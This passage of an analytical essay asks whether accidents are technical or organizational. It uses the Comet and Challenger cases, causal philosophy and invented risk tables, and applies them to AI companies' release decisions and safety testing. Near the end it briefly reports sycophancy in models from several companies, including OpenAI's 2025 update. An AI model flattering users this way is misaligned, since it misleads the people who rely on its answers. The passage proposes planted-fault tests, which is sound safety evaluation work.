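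A careful company's effect on public safety depends on whether it replaces its rivals or joins them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's model carries a 1% risk of disaster and a careless rival's carries 3%. If the careful company takes over the rival's market, the risk falls from 3% to 1%. If both release their models, the total risk is about 4%. If competition also makes the rival hurry, raising its risk to 4%, the total is about 5%.

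Amodei believes Anthropic's example improves its rivals' safety practices. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best company's standards are far too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

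The argument from rivals also applies to the third premise, that without the decision the accident would not have happened. If several companies were about to release similar models, one company's restraint might only have changed whose model caused the harm. This makes each company's decision matter less, but it is a poor excuse, because every company could use it and then all of them would release.

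An agreement among the companies would remove much of the competitive pressure. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. But the tests needed to show that safeguards are adequate don't exist yet, so the companies would still have to agree on what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

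The two sides disagree about whether to keep developing AI when its safety cannot be verified. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If a test is inconclusive, development continues under Amodei's rule but stops under theirs. Amodei's rule is reasonable for models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and METR's best guess was that the models of July 2026 were still too weak. The rule gets harder to defend as models become more capable, unless the tests improve as well.

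## Whether technical and organizational causes compete

Better tests would make AI releases safer, and so would waiting when tests are inconclusive. Likewise, either a stronger cabin or a decision to keep the aircraft grounded would have prevented the Comet accidents. A skeptic may therefore call the dispute a false dichotomy. If an accident requires both a fault in the machine and someone who operates it, there seems little point in arguing over which was the real cause. Decades of work by philosophers and biologists on similar disputes largely supports the skeptic about single accidents, but people still have to choose between remedies.

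### Shares of a single accident

In its simplest form, the Comet case has two conditions, and each could have gone either way:

| | Decision to fly | Decision to ground |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed cabin | Loss | No loss |
| Sound cabin | No loss | No loss |

The real case was more complicated, since a flawed Comet landed safely hundreds of times before its cabin burst. But a loss still required both a flaw and a flight.

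We can measure how much one condition contributed by changing it and holding the other fixed. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the efficacy of a cause as the effect with the cause minus the effect without it. If a loss counts as 1 and no loss as 0, the flaw in the cabin contributes 1 − 0 = 1 when the aircraft flies, and the decision to fly contributes 1 − 0 = 1 when the cabin is flawed. Each condition accounts for the whole loss, so the contributions add up to two losses, although only one aircraft crashed. If we measure each condition with the other absent, both contributions are zero. The contributions are equal in both cases, and neither method gives the percentage of the loss due to each condition.

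Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, are used to causal shares that total more than 100%. *The causal pie model* borrows the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wires, switches, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of these puts the lights out, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* also finds that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures can add up to more than 100%, and it therefore assigns the percentages to classes of combined causes. For the Comet, this would assign the full 100% to the combination of flaw and flight, which is correct but doesn't divide the percentage between the engineers and the managers.

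In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article about genes and environment reprinted as Lewontin (2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin illustrates the difficulty with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Other causes can be separated. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can work out what each force does alone and compare the results. The Comet is like the wall that needed one man's mortar and the other's bricks, because a flawed cabin causes no loss while it stays on the ground.

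Some philosophers think causation comes in degrees, though Woodward notes in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that most have assumed it does not. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could divide liability by comparing causes, and points out that calling one cause "more important" than another can mean several things. Courts can also divide damages by comparing how badly each party behaved, without deciding how much of the harm each party caused. Even if causation comes in degrees in other cases, the loss in the table depends on both conditions in the same way, so we have no reason there to rank one above the other.

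### Percentages from many accidents

Percentages make more sense for differences within a group. Northcott describes an imaginary farmer whose corn grows up to 60 centimeters taller with a better fertilizer, but only 10 centimeters taller with a better strain of seed. Fertilizer matters more for this farmer, but seed could matter more if the seeds were more varied and the fertilizers more similar.

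The same thing can happen with aircraft. If a researcher studies 100 aircraft that all fly, and ten have a fatal flaw, the flaw explains every difference between the aircraft that crash and those that don't. If another researcher studies 100 aircraft that all have the flaw, and an airline flies only ten of them, the airline's decision explains every difference. Both researchers are right about their own group, but neither has found out how important flaws and decisions are in general.

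Accident records resemble the first group, because they contain only machines that somebody operated. An analyst who compares those machines with others in service will find differences in the metal, the crew or the weather. But somebody decided to operate all of these machines, so that decision is easy to overlook.

Lewontin also warns against treating a percentage as a measure of how well a remedy would work. Genes may account for all the differences in a trait within a population, but a simple change in the environment might still alter the trait completely. He notes that doctors could not otherwise treat inherited disorders of metabolism. In the first group of aircraft, the flaw accounts for 100% of the differences, but grounding the fleet would still prevent every crash.

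Even if 90% of AI incidents were shown to be technical, better management might still be able to prevent more than 10% of them. Similarly, Reason estimated that at least 92% of the causes of nuclear events were man-made, but engineers may be able to address more than the remaining 8%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar subtraction in research on breast cancer. The major known risk factors account for about 25% of cases, and some reports have taken this to mean that the other 75% is not understood. These subtractions would be valid only if the shares had to add up to 100%.

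### Why people still name one cause

People nevertheless keep picking out one necessary condition as "the" cause. In the 19th century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill objected that the real cause is the whole set of conditions. The American philosopher David Lewis dismissed the rules for choosing among them as "principles of invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them. He thought that every event has an enormous causal history, and that explaining the event means giving some information about that history (*Causal Explanation*). On his view, a metallurgist and a sociologist can both explain an accident correctly by describing different parts of its history.

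The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that people follow rules when they choose which necessary condition to call a cause. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, summarizes their view that people choose a condition that is voluntary or abnormal. When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is the cause and the oxygen in the air is a mere condition. What seems abnormal depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an international food authority blames the government for not building up reserves, as other governments do.

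Later experiments support the idea that abnormality matters. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, described a machine that short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed much more that the red wire had caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the black wire had (2.7). Professional philosophers gave both statements higher ratings but showed the same preference. Nobody can blame a wire, so people were not just looking for someone to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that we pick out abnormal conditions because they are usually the best ones to change. Putting the red wire back in its place is less likely to cause new trouble than moving the black one.

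In the Comet case, the crack is like the red wire. Airliners are supposed to fly and their cabins are not supposed to burst, so people naturally call the accidents technical. The *Challenger* launch looks different because managers went ahead after engineers had warned them, and people expect managers to listen to such warnings. Both accidents needed a fault and a decision, but the fault stands out in the Comet case and the decision stands out in the *Challenger* case.

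The choice also depends on what the decision-makers knew. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, somebody leaves a small fire burning and a hurricane spreads it. We say that leaving the fire caused the destruction if the person knew from a reliable forecast that the hurricane was coming, and otherwise we tend to blame the hurricane. Lipton's explanation is that we judge whether an act made the harm more likely partly by what the person foresaw. NASA's managers had received a comparable warning, but de Havilland had not. Whether we call an accident "technical" or "organizational" therefore depends partly on what people knew, which also determines whether there was an organizational failure.

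Expectations change, however. De Havilland reused an old test section in 1953 and broke no rule. If a manufacturer had done the same after the British rules changed in 1956, investigators would probably have put that decision at the center of their report. As societies expect more of managers, accidents with much the same causes can be classified as organizational instead of technical. This may partly explain why safety experts saw one age follow another. It may also lead critics who judge the first age by later expectations to find organizational causes everywhere in it.

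In AI, releasing a model that nobody can verify is still normal, so people notice the model's strange behavior more than the release. Critics who call the release the cause are also saying that it should not be normal. That demand may be a good one, but they need to defend it, because the causal facts are the same whether or not the industry accepts the demand.

The abnormal condition also may not be the best one to change. Woodward considers a fire that needs both dry leaves and a lit match. Lit matches are rarer, so people call the match the cause, but removing the leaves would prevent the fire just as well. The better condition to change depends partly on which is easier to change, and a rare condition can be hard to change, as lightning is.

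### Different questions about the same accident

Lipton argues that Hart and Honoré put too much weight on abnormality, because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in a year with normal rain, while the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than a country that had stored food. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. The Swedish philosopher Germund Hesslow had also argued in the 1980s that causal explanations explain differences.

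The Comet raises several such questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did Comets break up when other airliners in service did not? | The stress at certain points in the cabin was very high. |
| Why was a Comet flying near Naples on 8 April 1954 and not standing in a hangar? | The minister and his advisers had allowed flights to resume. |
| Why did de Havilland think the cabin would last ten years when it would not? | Its test section had become stronger at the corners when engineers loaded it to twice its working pressure. |

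The decision to operate doesn't answer the first question, because other airlines had also decided to operate their aircraft. Nor does the high stress answer the second, since the cabin would have been just as flawed if the aircraft had stayed in the hangar. In the third case, a question about what an organization believed has a largely technical answer. At Aloha, a technical question has an organizational answer, because the airline's 737s had so much undetected damage as a result of its heavy schedule of short flights and its poor inspections.

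Lipton adds that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely. In his example, a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a truck at an intersection. Without the speeding, the car would have reached the intersection later and missed the truck. But arriving earlier did not make a collision more likely, so we don't call the speeding a cause.

This helps limit the otherwise endless search for earlier decisions. BOAC's order for Comets in 1947 helped put particular passengers on a particular flight, but nothing suggests that it made the cabin more likely to burst, so we can leave it out for the same reason as the speeding. We should keep the 1954 decision to let Comets fly again, because a grounded aircraft can't break up in the air.

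How much difference a decision made also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Northcott imagines that Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, and that Watson would have done it if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. An AI company that says a rival would have released a similar model anyway is choosing the second comparison. The first is more useful to a regulator that could restrain both companies.

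Asking more precise questions does not settle every dispute. Lewontin distinguishes causes that work together from alternatives, only one of which can be right. In 1954, fire and metal fatigue were alternative explanations for the Comet crashes, and only evidence could decide between them. Technical and organizational explanations can also conflict when they are used to support opposing claims about prevention. Boeing's false belief about cracks and Aloha's poor maintenance can both help explain the Aloha accident, but whether better maintenance would have prevented it is a factual question on which people can still disagree.

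### Comparing remedies

A manager with a limited budget has to choose between remedies even if nobody can say how much each cause contributed. *Unraveling Causality* usefully distinguishes the question "why does it happen?" from the question "what if?", and comparing remedies answers the second.

Take a new machine that has a fatal defect with probability 0.2. If there is a defect, tests find it with probability 0.5. If the tests find it, managers ignore the finding with probability 0.3 and operate the machine anyway. They also operate it whenever the tests find nothing. These numbers are invented. The probability that a defective machine goes into service is

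0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.13

The first 0.5 in the brackets is the share of defects that the tests miss, and 0.5 × 0.3 is the share that managers know about and ignore. If managers heed every finding, only the missed defects remain and the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the tests instead find 90% of defects, the risk falls to 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.074. With both improvements, it falls to 0.02.

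| | Managers ignore 30% of findings | Managers heed every finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find 50% of defects | 13% | 10% |
| Tests find 90% of defects | 7.4% | 2% |

Acting on every finding cuts the risk by 3 percentage points when tests are poor and by 5.4 when they are good, because managers can only act on what the tests find. Better tests likewise cut the risk more when managers act on the results.

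The table also shows why we can't divide the credit between the two improvements, which together cut the risk by 11 points. If the company improves the tests first, they appear to contribute 5.6 points and better management 5.4. If it reforms management first, management appears to contribute 3 points and the tests 8. But a manager doesn't need to divide the credit, only to know how much each improvement would cut the risk from where the company is now.

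The company stops a defective machine only if the tests find the defect and the managers act on it, so the chance of stopping one is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Raising the smaller probability by ten points helps more than raising the larger one by ten points. Here that means improving the tests, but if the tests already found 90% of defects, it would mean improving how managers respond.

The Comet and *Challenger* are close to the two extremes. De Havilland's strength tests could hardly have revealed fatigue, so managers had no finding to heed before the Comet entered service. By the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, the engineers had already identified the danger, but the response was inadequate.

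In practice the two numbers may affect each other. If more sensitive tests also raise more false alarms, managers may start to ignore the findings. Suppose the tests' detection rate rises to 90% but managers then ignore half of the findings. The risk is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.11, and most of the benefit of the better tests is lost.

Managers can also hold a machine back when the tests have found nothing, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. If the tests find only 10% of defects, the risk is 18.6%, and heeding every finding reduces it only to 18%. Holding back half of the machines that pass would reduce it to 9.6%. Heeding test results reduces risk most when the tests are good, while holding machines back without a finding reduces it most when the tests are poor. However, the company would also hold back half of the sound machines, which are 80% of the total,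 without knowing which ones they were.

### Keeping or dropping the distinction

The best reasons for distinguishing technical from organizational causes are practical. A metallurgist can find a crack but may not know whether a company's managers listen to its engineers. A test tank and an independent safety office are separate budget items. In court, a claim that a product was defective requires different evidence from a claim that its maker was negligent.

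The two kinds of explanation also lead to different predictions. If an accident came mainly from a technical fault, other organizations that use the same technology should have similar accidents. The Elba and Naples aircraft broke up in much the same way, though one had a BOAC crew and the other a South African Airways crew. Sycophancy has also appeared in models from several companies. If an accident came mainly from how an organization makes decisions, that organization should have further accidents, even from different technical faults. NASA lost one shuttle because of a rubber seal and another because of a piece of foam. Calling all of these accidents simply "systemic" would make it harder to predict where the next one will happen.

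The best reason to drop the distinction between technical and organizational causes is that it doesn't tell us how to classify the tests. In the example, the tests find half of the defects. That result is partly organizational, because the company chose the tests and paid for them, and partly technical, because the machine is hard to test. De Havilland could have fitted more strain gauges, but no manager could have made every cabin last equally long. If engineers are responsible for the machine and a management consultant is responsible for the organization, perhaps nobody will ask whether the tests measure the right thing. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it used users' ratings both to train and to test its update. Advocates of the systems approach are right that somebody has to examine the machine and the organization together.

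We can keep most of the distinction by asking what the best available tests would have found. If they would have found 60% of defects and the company's tests found 50%, the 10-point gap is organizational. The remaining 40% is technical for now, because no organization could have done better at the time. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was organizational, since outsiders had already published such tests, while the lack of a test that can verify a model's alignment is technical. As methods improve, more failures to detect defects become organizational, and companies can contribute to that improvement by funding research. The distinction is therefore useful for choosing remedies and assigning responsibility, but not for classifying whole accidents as either technical or organizational.

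### What data could show which remedy does more

Lewontin recommends finding out how each genotype turns out in each environment, a relationship he calls the norm of reaction, instead of dividing causes into shares. The equivalent for accidents would be a table like the one above, but with real accident rates for each combination of technology and organization. To fill it in, researchers need to compare similar machines under different managers, and different machines under similar managers. Comparing airlines would suit this purpose better than Vaughan's comparison of NASA with air traffic control, because many airlines fly the same type of aircraft.

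For AI, the closest equivalent is a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which many companies can run with different safeguards. If some of them had far more incidents than others with similar users and tasks, the difference could not come from the model. Researchers could also compare different models that go through the same company's review. Nobody seems to have published either comparison. The AI Incident Database can't replace them because it collects reports of harm without recording how much people use each system, which researchers would need to know to calculate incident rates.

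Researchers would also need to compare many launches. In the invented example, heeding every finding cuts the risk from 13% to 10% when tests are poor. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,800 launches by each kind of organization. When tests are good, the risk falls from 7.4% to 2%, and they would need about 240 by each. Nobody should want to wait for that many accidents, and the leading AI companies release far fewer comparable models than either comparison requires.

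Measuring the two parts of the process directly would be quicker. Developers can plant a fault in a model and count how often testers find it without being told about it. Reviewers can count how often a company's past test findings led managers to delay or change a release. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the first number would probably be too high. The second number requires records of what a company found and did before each release, including the releases it stopped, and AI companies rarely let outsiders see these.
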